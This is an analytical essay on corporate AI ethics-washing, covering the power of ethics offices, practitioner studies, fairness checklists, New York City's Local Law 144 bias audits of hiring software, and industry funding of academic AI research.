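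A company that sells software for ranking job applicants might require a fairness review before each release. Managers could ignore the policy and release products without a review, or staff could hold every review and file every form without the findings ever changing a product. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, who study organisations, call both failures decoupling and think the second kind has become more common. Outsiders now treat an ignored policy as a moral failure, so organisations take more care to be seen following theirs. They can still do so without results, especially where results are hard to measure, as they are in AI ethics. A critic who demands proof that the reviews take place may therefore receive complete minutes without learning anything about the software.

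### When an ethics office has power

An ethics office is meant to bring an organisation's AI work into line with its stated values. A symbolic ethics office advertises those values but has no power over what the organisation builds or sells. It may still have sincere members who give good advice, so neither sincerity nor good advice reliably distinguishes it from an office that has such power.

A better test comes from a theory that David Hickson and colleagues published in 1971 to explain why some departments get their way and others don't. They argued that a department has power when the rest of the organisation depends on it. For an ethics office, this means meeting three conditions together:

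- **It copes with uncertainty.** A company can't be sure how a new product will affect people, how customers will use it or how regulators will react. The office must influence what the company does about this, for instance by helping to decide whether the product is ready.
- **It is hard to replace.** Its staff need to understand ethics, know enough about AI to spot the technical choices that could hurt someone, and get on with engineers. If another department or a contractor could do the same job, the company can ignore the office.
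- **It is central.** Other departments' work passes through it, and the company's main business would soon suffer if it closed.

Companies seldom have a commercial reason to let an ethics office become important. Customers and campaigners can give them one by threatening their sales or reputation, and governments can do the same with rules and penalties. Investors or engineers whom a company needs to keep may also insist on ethical standards. But campaigners run short of money, and politicians who rely on donations from technology companies may not want to confront them.

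An office that taught every product team to find and fix its own problems would do worse on the second condition, because it would be easier to replace, even though the company would presumably behave better. An office with no power might still do some good, if one of its posters made a researcher notice a harm she would otherwise have missed. The test is most useful for offices that a company presents as a check on its decisions.

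### Google's nine-day council

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to consider hard questions under the company's AI principles, such as face recognition and fairness. Its eight members included Luciano Floridi, who had helped write the European Commission's ethics guidelines. The members were unpaid and would meet four times a year, and Google's product teams were free to ignore their recommendations.

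More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against one member of the council, Kay Coles James, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. She was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it.

Google's council fails the test of centrality, because no project had to pass through it and engineers could have carried on if it had never met. It also decided nothing, so it could not cope with uncertainty on Google's behalf. Some of its members had expertise that would have been hard to find elsewhere, but an office has to pass all three tests.

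This judgment is about the council's design, because the council had no record to assess. Google might have chosen to follow its advice. The company also had internal staff who reviewed projects against its principles, and we can't infer from the council's weakness whether they had any power. The employees who signed the petition evidently had some, since Google gave way to them within days. It couldn't easily replace thousands of skilled workers.

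### What to ask a company

Outsiders can't watch an ethics office at work, but they can ask about it. The most useful question is whether the office has the right to refuse a project and has ever done so. Journalists or regulators could also ask what would go wrong if it closed, whether other departments follow its requirements, who can dismiss its members, and whether former employees may criticise the company freely. An office that has never refused a project may have persuaded teams to drop bad ideas early. In that case, the company should be able to name projects that the office changed or delayed.

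A company that advertises its ethics office takes on a duty to answer questions about it. If the company replies with a link to its marketing material, or doesn't reply, that is a reason to suspect the office is symbolic, though a small office might just be too busy. Good answers deserve some suspicion too, because a large company can pay people to write them, while a dated record of a refused project is harder to produce on request.

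Even an office with real power can be part of ethics-washing. An under-resourced office does what it promises but is too small for the company. It might review early research carefully while the company releases dozens of finished products without review. A selectively committed office enforces the rules until they become inconvenient, like the hypothetical firm that skipped ethical review whenever a large customer was waiting. Asking about budgets, staff numbers and missed reviews can expose both problems.

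An office that has been co-opted by colleagues who are doing something wrong is harder to detect. It might make sure that researchers get consent from the people they study, while using its authority to hide misconduct that would cost the company a fortune if it came out. It would do well on the power test, so somebody outside the company's chain of command needs to check its work.

### What people inside companies report

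*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who work on AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. It includes only studies that collected evidence from practitioners, for example through interviews, surveys or workshops, and leaves out papers that only proposed a new tool or set of principles. The nine reviewers include Andrew Selbst and Hanna Wallach, whose earlier papers examined the traps of abstraction and the measurement of fairness.

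Researchers have found progress in how companies work on fairness. In the early studies, many practitioners had never tested a product for fairness, and those who did test often discovered problems by chance or in "water cooler conversations". Since 2023, more practitioners have described regular procedures and specialist jobs. Some companies have replaced voluntary guidelines with compulsory checklists and internal audits. Developers now adapt free software toolkits for measuring fairness, which many participants in earlier studies had never heard of. In some workplaces, keeping good records of a model's performance counts towards an employee's own targets.

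Most of these comparisons involve different people at different companies, so some of the change could come from who agreed to be interviewed. In a follow-up study, one researcher avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought people around them had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

More than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Responsible AI teams are short of staff and have to work within the deadlines and budgets that product teams set, which may leave time only for a superficial check. Managers often resist when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups tend to do worse than large companies, because they are trying to survive.

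More than 120 studies also found that people doing the work lacked knowledge or training. In one, participants tried to remove bias by deleting data on sex, which left all the data correlated with sex in place. In another, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then cited the ones they picked as evidence that the model was fair. The metrics usually conflict, so someone who runs enough of them has a good chance of finding one that the product passes.

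Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of the studies with an average of 27 participants, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. The review therefore documents staff experience well but gives little evidence about whether products improved. The figure of 120 is a number of studies, so it doesn't mean that three-quarters of companies neglect the work. Most of the research concerns predictive systems, and Deng and colleagues list OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the companies researchers still need to study.

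Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies of the kind they were reviewing. Microsoft benefits if the public believes the industry is improving, so the affiliation is a better reason to doubt the findings of progress than the findings of neglect.

More committees and forms may not be progress. The review compares them to what Lauren Edelman found in her research on how American employers responded to anti-discrimination laws. The laws were vague about what employers had to do, so employers created personnel departments and procedures. Courts came to accept these as evidence of fair treatment, even where the treatment hadn't changed. Deng and colleagues suspect something similar has begun in responsible AI.

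*Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers* (Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins, 2026), a smaller interview study, gives a bleaker account of AI and software engineers from start-ups, large technology companies, financial firms and universities. All of them showed what the study calls "ethical awareness without ethical agency". They knew about the harms AI can do and often wanted to prevent them, but could not influence the outcome. One participant considered all the concerns valid but said, "I think none of them get raised."

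Vlasceanu and colleagues blame five features of the engineers' workplaces. Many engineers work far from the people who will use the product. They leave ethics to tools and tick-boxes, and their managers reward speed. Commercial pressure wears down their motivation over the years. Companies also ask them to make ethical judgements they have not been trained to make. The researchers conclude that more ethics training will not fix the problem, which seems right about the first four features but too strong about the lack of training.

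The study also concludes that responsible AI has become "performance rather than practice". This is hard to reconcile with reports of developers who now test for fairness out of habit, unless nobody acts on the results. Bromley and Powell would expect that, but interviews with engineers can't show how often it happens.

### How a checklist becomes a formality

Checklists are one of the main ways companies try to turn a principle into a routine. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies to design a fairness checklist. Most earlier AI ethics checklists consisted of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a process for assessing risks, and a team can truthfully answer yes to that question without assessing any risks.

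Checklists had already failed in aviation. After several crashes in the 1980s, researchers found that pilots skipped items that seemed redundant or ran several together, and so missed critical actions. Aircraft manufacturers had often written the lists, and airlines seldom adapted them to how their own crews worked.

The practitioners expected similar trouble with fairness. One recalled colleagues who wrongly believed that completing a security checklist had made their software secure. Another warned that any item with a numerical target would be "easy to game". For example, if a team had to keep the gap in error rates between groups below five percentage points, it could combine several small groups until the gap disappeared. A third said that companies reward product managers for appearing to have done the right thing.

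Madaio and colleagues modeled their fairness checklist on those in structural engineering, which engineers use to confirm that the right people have met and discussed what might go wrong. A team uses the fairness checklist, which has no pass marks, to examine its plans for possible harm to particular groups and to decide for itself what fairness should mean for the product.

A checklist can also protect the person who raises a problem. After hospitals introduced surgical checklists, nurses felt more able to speak up about safety, and surgeons were more likely to listen. One practitioner described a similar change at a technology company that had begun checking whether disabled people could use its products. At first, teams still released products that failed the check. Later, a failure stopped the release, even if only one person had asked for the review.

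Participants thought that a fairness checklist could work in the same way if senior managers backed it. They also wanted its items to come up when a team already pauses, and they wanted guidance on difficult items and freedom to adapt the list to their product. The risk is that teams could use that freedom to remove awkward items.

Four years later, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations to fit the same checklist to their own projects. Some found the exercise valuable in itself, because arguing about which items to keep made colleagues more aware of possible harms. They could also refer back to the discussion in later disputes.

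Other participants struggled to turn the items into tasks. One loved a question about who would gain or lose power because of the system, but expected colleagues to reply, "Well, what do I do about that?" A development team usually works from a list of tasks with owners and deadlines, and comparing error rates fits easily into such a list. A busy team is likely to drop a question about power first because it doesn't fit, even though that question is much closer to what people outside the company complain about.

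Participants also didn't know who had the authority to stop a project. The checklist tells teams to consider abandoning development if they can't remove a harm, but a data scientist who reaches that item usually can't make that decision. One practitioner feared that people would treat the list as "busywork" if a compliance officer imposed it on every project. The same person thought it was useful for teams that discuss ethics in good faith, but had no idea how to get a company to have those discussions.

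Both studies mainly record what practitioners expected of a checklist. Only three of the 13 people in the second study had already used the checklist being studied, and neither study measured whether any product became fairer. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, and in 2024 they studied a checklist their own group had designed.

### Who carries the risk

Companies often make one person or a small team responsible for getting everyone else to take ethics seriously. Metcalf, Moss and boyd, in *Owning Ethics* (2019), call these employees "ethics owners". In corporate language, owning a project means being responsible for it, often across several departments, but not always having control over it. After talking to people in such jobs, Metcalf and colleagues warned that the industry's older beliefs in meritocracy, technological solutionism and market fundamentalism could absorb its new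 commitment to ethics. A manager with these beliefs might assume that clever engineers can work out the ethics for themselves, look for software to do it, and approve the result only if it is profitable.

Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The interviewees rarely met open hostility. A typical colleague told them, "I'm happy to help you," but difficulties began when they wanted something changed. Product launches set the timetable, so teams were liable to leave a problem alone if fixing it would delay a release. Companies rewarded measurable results, and an ethics worker can't easily quantify a harm that never happened. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships these workers depended on, so they had to start again with new colleagues.

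Because these workers had little formal authority, they relied on persuasion and risked their reputations each time they objected. The researchers found this especially damaging for workers from marginalised backgrounds, whose communities the work is often supposed to protect. Participants in the first checklist study had similar worries. One said that the only way to raise a concern was to be an "annoying squeaky wheel". Another had heard senior staff tell a room full of junior designers to do the ethical thing and not worry about their careers.

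Interviews like these could exaggerate the obstacles, because the researchers told participants that the study was about barriers. The interviews could also miss the worst cases. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, and many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers.

Some of the conflicts have become public, including Google's dismissal of the researcher Timnit Gebru in 2020. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected to confidentiality agreements that barred them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be at fault. Such agreements also make it harder for outsiders to find out whether an ethics office has any power.

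### The teams that companies closed

In November 2022, a week after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company laid off almost all of its team for machine learning ethics, transparency and accountability. In 2021 the team had tested the software that cropped photographs in users' feeds and found that it somewhat favoured white people over Black people and women over men. Twitter then largely gave up automatic cropping and let users choose how their pictures appeared.

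The Twitter case shows a problem with the power test, because an ethics team can be effective while its managers support it and still be easy for new owners to remove. Twitter's team had changed a product that millions of people used, so it was more than symbolic. But the site kept running after the team had gone, which suggests that the team was never central to the business.

Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in March 2023 as part of 10,000 company-wide job cuts. The team had helped product designers apply the company's principles. It had about 30 members at its largest, but a reorganisation had already reduced it to seven. At the time, Microsoft was hurrying to put OpenAI's models into its products. It kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets rules for the whole company, and said it had increased the number of people doing such work elsewhere. In 2024 it reported that more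 than 400 employees worked on responsible AI, over half of them full-time.

Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. In November 2023 it split up a separate Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to generative AI, saying they would continue to support responsible development there.

Ethics staff who are spread among product teams may hear about a problem sooner and influence the design more easily than colleagues in a separate office. But they may also report to a manager whose bonus depends on the launch they want to delay. Headcounts like Microsoft's don't show whether any ethics staff can stop a release.

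Companies have also reorganised teams set up to deal with the risks of more powerful AI. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024 and its AGI Readiness team that October. Across the industry, Deng and colleagues found more dedicated responsible AI jobs in the most recent studies, but many are insecure, and product development still gets far more staff. Practitioners have sometimes won resources by pointing to legal risk. In several studies, companies began hiring people and writing internal rules because they expected regulation, before anyone could enforce it.

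## Bias audits of hiring software

In July 2023, New York City began enforcing the world's first law requiring bias audits of commercial hiring software. A bias audit compares a system's results across groups, usually by sex, race and ethnicity. New York's audits depend on a calculation that American officials adopted in the 1970s, long before employers had software to rank applicants.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

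A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who get through. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. If an employer interviews 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.40/0.50, or 0.8.

Under federal guidelines from 1978, American agencies generally treat a selection rate for one group that is below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate as evidence that the selection method works against that group. This four-fifths rule began in California in 1972. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins and Chen (2024) found no official explanation for the number. According to one recollection they quote, the drafters wanted a proper statistical test but knew that enforcement staff could not run one, and they chose 80 per cent as a compromise between those who wanted 70 and those who wanted 90.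 The rule later helped the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which faced up to 80,000 investigations a year, decide which cases to look at first.

The agencies themselves called the four-fifths rule a rule of thumb and "not intended as a legal definition". American disparate impact law covers practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. Someone bringing a claim has to choose a suitable population for comparison, show a difference and connect it to a particular practice. The employer can then argue that the business needs the practice, and the parties may dispute whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. Courts give more weight to statistical significance tests than to the four-fifths rule, and a federal court has held that an employer could not defeat a claim just by satisfying the rule.

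In the first version of the paper, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) argued that responsible AI researchers had mistaken this one part of the law for the whole. Programmers then built the ratio into popular fairness toolkits under the name "disparate impact". An engineer who sees a result of 0.83 beside that label could easily conclude that the product is legal.

The rule is also a poor guide to which cases deserve a closer look. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths” Rule*, call it a crude test that will often flag too much and too little. If a small firm interviews four of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.75 and the firm fails, though the gap could easily be due to chance. A large firm that interviews 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women passes with a ratio of 0.84, even though chance would almost never produce a gap that size.

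### Good ratios from bad tools

A program that ignored every application and picked 30 per cent of each group at random would have a perfect impact ratio of 1.0, apart from small chance variations. The ratio measures who gets through, but not whether the tool chose them for a good reason.

Combining data from several employers can also produce a misleading ratio. In this example, two employers use the same software.

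| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Employer B | 160 of 200 (80%) | 480 of 1,000 (48%) | 0.60 |
| Pooled data | 660 of 1,200 (55%) | 540 of 1,200 (45%) | 0.82 |

At each employer, women were accepted at only 60 per cent of the men's rate, far below the four-fifths threshold, but the combined figures pass. This happens because employer B accepts a larger share of both sexes than employer A, and most of the women applied to B while most of the men applied to A. Pooling the data therefore raises women's overall acceptance rate relative to men's.

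The third problem arises when a vendor can choose which metric to report. Suppose a biased tool has a 0.3 probability of passing any one of 12 metrics, and the results are independent. The probability that it fails all 12 is 0.7 to the 12th power, or about 0.014, so it has a 98.6 per cent chance of passing at least one, and the vendor can advertise that result. In practice the results are not independent, because analysts calculate the metrics from the same decisions. If the tool always passed or failed all 12 together, the chance would be 30 per cent. If passing one metric tended to mean failing another, as is often the case with fairness metrics, the chance could be higher than 98.6 per cent.

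None of this requires bad faith, although people can also game audits deliberately, which is a form of fairwashing.

### Audits that vendors bought

Before any law required audits, some vendors paid for their own. HireVue, an American company that sells software for scoring recorded job interviews, drew years of criticism for analysing applicants' faces. In January 2021 it announced that it had stopped doing so, and publicised an audit by mathematician Cathy O'Neil's consulting firm. HireVue said the audit confirmed that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias.

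Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, read the audit and disagreed that it supported such a broad claim. The auditors had examined one use of the product, a ready-made test for people early in their careers. They had not examined the facial analysis or the employee performance predictions that critics had objected to.

The pymetrics audit was more thorough. The company had applicants play short computer games and compared their play with that of a client's successful employees. It promised to check its models against the four-fifths rule before using them. In 2020 it paid computer scientists at Northeastern University, led by Christo Wilson, to find out whether it kept that promise. They inspected the source code and data and concluded that it did. Pymetrics employees co-authored the paper reporting the results, which is a reason for some caution, but the audit tested a specific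 claim that could have turned out false.

If ethics-washing is judged by behaviour, pymetrics was not doing it, because its conduct matched what it had said. But the audit did not test whether applicants who play the games the way good employees do become good employees themselves. HireVue's audit did not test whether its product predicts job performance either. A tool that does not predict job performance at all could pass either kind of audit and still reject thousands of people for no reason.

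American law gives vendors little incentive to fill this gap. Under the 1978 guidelines, an employer generally has to show that a test is job-related only if it has an adverse impact. A vendor can therefore reduce the chance that anyone will demand proof that its product works by keeping its ratios above 0.8.

### What New York requires

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021. It bars employers and employment agencies from screening people with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications the tool will assess. Fines run up to $1,500 for repeated violations, and each day of unlawful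 use counts as a separate violation.

The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median of all applicants. Those shares may have little to do with who gets an interview. Suppose 1,000 people apply and the employer interviews the 20 with the highest scores. Men and women could be equally likely to score above the median, for a ratio of 1.0, while all 20 interviews go to men.

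The audit that Local Law 144 requires does not cover age or disability, and the law sets no minimum impact ratio. In an example in the city's rules, an invented tool that rates applicants for "culture fit" gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33. An employer with that result could comply with the law by posting it, although the applicants could still sue under other laws.

The ratio is unstable for small groups. In another invented audit in the rules, the tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79, and selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. The rules allow auditors to leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, as long as they explain why and report the group's size and selection rate. This is statistically reasonable, but the smallest groups may get no ratio.

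### How the rules narrowed the law

The Council wrote the law to cover tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. After two drafts and two rounds of public comment, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, limited that phrase to three situations. An employer needs an audit if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

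Suppose two shops buy the same hiring software. The first bases 40 per cent of its decision on the software's score and 30 per cent each on the interview and references, so it needs an audit. The second weights all three equally, so it does not. An applicant cannot tell how either shop weights the three.

The rules also weakened the part of the law that came closest to a right of appeal. The statute requires the notice to allow a candidate to request "an alternative selection process", but the rules do not require employers to provide one. The notice must only explain how to request one if it is available. An employer can therefore refuse a candidate's request for human review without breaking this law.

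Employers may also rely on pooled data from several users of a tool, but they must contribute their own if they have any. So employers A and B in the earlier example could both lawfully publish the ratio of 0.82. If there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data instead.

Some changes made the law stricter. DCWP barred auditors from having a financial interest in the employer or vendor, and the final version covered a wider range of software techniques. It also required the published summary to include the number of people the auditor had left out because their sex or race was unknown.

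### Looking for the audits

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for employers' bias audits in autumn 2023, as job seekers would. The study used a random sample of 391 employers, most of which had hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, checking its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages.

The researchers and their collaborators found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13; 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

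The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, or may have sent notices by email, which the students could not see because they did not apply. Others may have decided that the tool had little influence on their hiring. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is disobeying the law or is exempt from it. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York.

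The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Under the 2 per cent exception, employers had left out a fifth of the ratios, mostly for Indigenous groups. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several said clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit. Wright and colleagues also knew of one employer that, before their search began, had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8.

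Employers have a reason to hide bad results, because a published ratio of 0.6 could help applicants or the EEOC bring a case that costs much more than the fines, which could in theory reach $547,500 a year. The researchers could not check the auditors' second-hand accounts, so nobody knows how many audits are missing. But if employers mostly withhold the bad ones, the published ratios will make hiring software look fairer than it is.

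### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, tried to collect every audit that employers, vendors and auditors had published under the law up to early November 2024. After hundreds of hours of searching, they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. These included audits for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500. An industry report had found that more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants, but the two figures are not directly comparable because much of that software may fall outside the law.

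Gerchick and colleagues concluded that the audits were inadequate for judging whether a tool was biased. Many audits did not make clear whose data they had pooled, and some used test data in ways the researchers considered problematic. The researchers also found that many tools could be violating the four-fifths rule, depending on how applicants who had not stated their sex or race had fared.

In a hypothetical example, a tool selects 400 of 1,000 men and 340 of 1,000 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.85. The tool also selects 100 of another 500 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 500 were women, the tool would have selected 440 of 1,500 women, and the ratio would fall to 0.73. That assumption is extreme, but a reader could not rule it out from the published ratio.

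Newspapers told readers that the law made companies prove their software "isn't sexist or racist". An employer can benefit from that belief without saying anything untrue. When it posts the required table, people who have heard about the law assume the software passed a test, though the law has no pass mark.

### The agency and its auditors

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a report on how DCWP had enforced the law during its first two years (Audit Report 2024-N-6, as identified in Cunningham and Witt, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). The Comptroller's staff concluded that the city had no effective system of enforcement.

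DCWP had mostly waited for complaints and received very few. The state auditors tested the process by calling 311, the city's information line. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 per cent of the test calls never reached the department. Staff told one caller to take the complaint to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

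DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data, and how the companies had posted the results. DCWP had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

These were potential violations, and one company could account for several of them. But the sample probably overstates compliance with the law. The 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the reviews left out employers that posted none.

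The department replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training, and interviews and demonstrations of the software where appropriate. It declined to investigate why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to look fully into the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had identified. Since applicants can rarely tell how much weight an employer gives to a score, a system that relies on their complaints will miss most violations.

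The following month, Mayor Zohran Mamdani appointed Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, as the department's commissioner. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes an early focus on hidden fees, subscriptions and delivery workers' pay, and does not mention hiring software. By November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) was advising companies to list their automated hiring tools. It reported that DCWP had more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and an interest in algorithmic decisions. Levine also told the city in the autumn that his AI strategy would emphasise enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

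The law firms that publish these alerts sell compliance advice, so they have a reason to make enforcement sound imminent. The department has changed more than the rules for hiring software. In August 2026, DCWP's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* still directed employers to the 2023 rule. DCWP invited complaints there about a missing audit, summary or notice, but not about a bad result. The New York City Council has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, in *Local Law 25 of 2026*.

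### Who decides what compliance means

The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that regulated organisations help create the meaning of the laws they are supposed to obey, a theory she called "legal endogeneity". Deng and colleagues compared her research with the growth of responsible AI.

Lawyers and personnel managers first worked out what the vague anti-discrimination laws might require, usually with the aim of avoiding lawsuits. Companies then copied each other's policies and offices until these seemed normal. Finally, the courts accepted them. Edelman and her colleagues examined about a thousand federal employment discrimination decisions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges had become more likely to defer to such arrangements.

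Local Law 144 fits the first part of this theory well. The law's phrase "substantially assist" was vague, and employers, software developers, law firms and advocacy groups told DCWP how to interpret it. Gerchick and colleagues cite research showing that industry lobbying shaped the definition of the tools covered. But lobbying is ordinary politics, and Edelman was more interested in what happens once a rule exists. The 23 employers that told Wright and colleagues they were exempt are better evidence for her theory. Each had applied the definition to itself, and nobody outside had checked.

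The number 0.8 is another example. The city did not make it a pass mark, but auditors and employers already knew it, so they have a strong incentive to aim for it.

The next part of the theory fits New York poorly. The employers Edelman studied readily adopted visible signs of compliance, but most employers in the Cornell sample posted nothing. This may be because an equal opportunity policy costs little and can help an employer in court, while an audit may produce a number that helps the other side. DLA Piper suggests that companies with an existing audit consider having outside lawyers review it under legal privilege, which would normally keep the findings from opponents. Companies in New York seem to have influenced the law's meaning mainly by deciding when it applies, and much less by making superficial audits acceptable.

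The evidence on the last stage is mixed. DCWP found only one problem in 32 companies, which looks like deference, although a shortage of staff and expertise could also explain it. The Comptroller's staff then rejected DCWP's work, the opposite of what Edelman would lead us to expect. Judges may still come to treat a posted audit as a sign of fair hiring. Under a new Connecticut law, using an automated tool is no defence against a discrimination claim, but courts may consider an employer's testing for bias.

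### What publication made possible

The best defence of Local Law 144 is that it gave outsiders data on how hiring tools treat different groups. Before 2023, they usually had to rely on whatever the vendor chose to release. Gerchick and colleagues have put the results of all the audits they could verify into a public dataset, along with the code for adding more.

The state Comptroller's auditors could check DCWP's reviews only because some employers had posted their audits. For a private audit like the one pymetrics bought, they would have needed the company's consent. In Gorz's terms, the duty to publish is a modest reform that gives critics some power in the next dispute.

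That power is limited because employers can easily avoid publishing audits or erase those they have published. Gerchick and colleagues noticed employers and auditors posting new audits at the same web address as the old ones, which erased the earlier results. They recommend a central public collection of audits in a standard format, with earlier versions preserved. This would make the existing data far more useful, but it would not bring in employers that claim to be exempt. To include them, the city would have to require companies to report every hiring tool they use, even those they think the law doesn't cover.

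The defence also depends on legislators learning from a weak law and writing a stronger one. Connecticut's legislators drew on laws such as New York's when they wrote their own, which takes effect in October 2027. They kept the notices to applicants but left out the compulsory audits.

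## Company money and academic research

Much of what the public knows about New York's hiring audits comes from university researchers. But university researchers also conducted the pymetrics audit, which the company paid for and helped write up. Its authors presented it at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), a leading academic meeting. Critics who speak of the "capture of academia" fear that companies influence the people meant to check on them. The phrase combines three claims that need different evidence.

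| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Companies pay for much of the field | A count of grants, salaries and equipment, with a clear rule for what counts as a tie |
| Their money shifts which questions researchers ask | A comparison of topics between funded and unfunded researchers, ideally before and after the money arrived |
| Their money changes what researchers conclude | Many studies of the same question, some funded and some not, that reach different answers |

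A company could fund half of a field without affecting what anyone studies, or fund very little and still sway the few studies that legislators read.

### Counting the ties

The best-known figures come from *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), which searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for links to 14 large technology companies. Of these professors, 49 had published on the ethics of AI since 2015, and 33 of those gave enough information to judge. Nineteen of the 33 (58 per cent) had received a grant or award from one of the companies. Counting student fellowships and past jobs, including internships, raised the number to 32 (97 per cent).

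The 97 per cent figure leaves out 16 people whose finances were unclear. If none of them had a tie, the share would be 65 per cent. The figure also counts an internship decades ago the same as a current grant. The share with direct grants was 58 per cent, the same as among AI professors in general at the same universities (48 of 83), so the companies do not seem to have singled out ethicists. *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited* (2023) makes another of the study's findings sound broader than it was. It repeats that 59 per cent of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in top journals had an author with company ties, but the original count was ten of 17 position papers in *Nature* and *Science*.

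Counting the funders that papers acknowledge gives a much lower figure. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined 49,811 papers from leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged company money rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, about five times as many papers acknowledged public or non-profit funders. These counts are low because authors forget or omit some funders. The study describes company-funded research as insular because such papers cite each other more than other papers cite them, but its results show an even stronger in-group preference among publicly funded papers and among unfunded ones.

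Abeba Birhane's doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), covers 100 of the most cited papers from two machine learning conferences. The share with a company author or funder rose from 43 per cent in 2008–09 to 79 per cent in 2018–19. Färber and Tampakis's *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023) reports that universities still write the vast majority of AI papers, but that papers with a company author attract more citations.

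Changes in definition can exaggerate the growth of company involvement in research. *The Elephant in the Room* (2023) found that about a quarter of papers at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, had an author from one of the 100 largest technology companies in 2019–21. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture* (2023) put the company share at 44 per cent in 2022 and presented this as a rise, but it counted authors from any for-profit organisation and sampled only 100 papers.

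The newest measurements show the opposite trend. Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026), in *Open Science, Closed Models*, studied 104,226 papers from 2018 to 2025 that cite a foundation model, a large AI model that others can adapt to many tasks. Among the computer science papers, the share with a company co-author fell from 19.2 per cent in 2018–22 to 9.1 per cent in 2023–25. The number of papers in the whole sample roughly tripled over the period, so the smaller share doesn't necessarily mean that fewer company researchers took part.

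### Renting the laboratory

Researchers who no longer write papers with companies may still depend on those companies' products. Anyone can download an "open-weight" model and run it on their own computers. Other models stay on the company's computers, and researchers send them questions over the internet. The company can change or withdraw such a model at any time, and then nobody outside the company can repeat experiments that used it.

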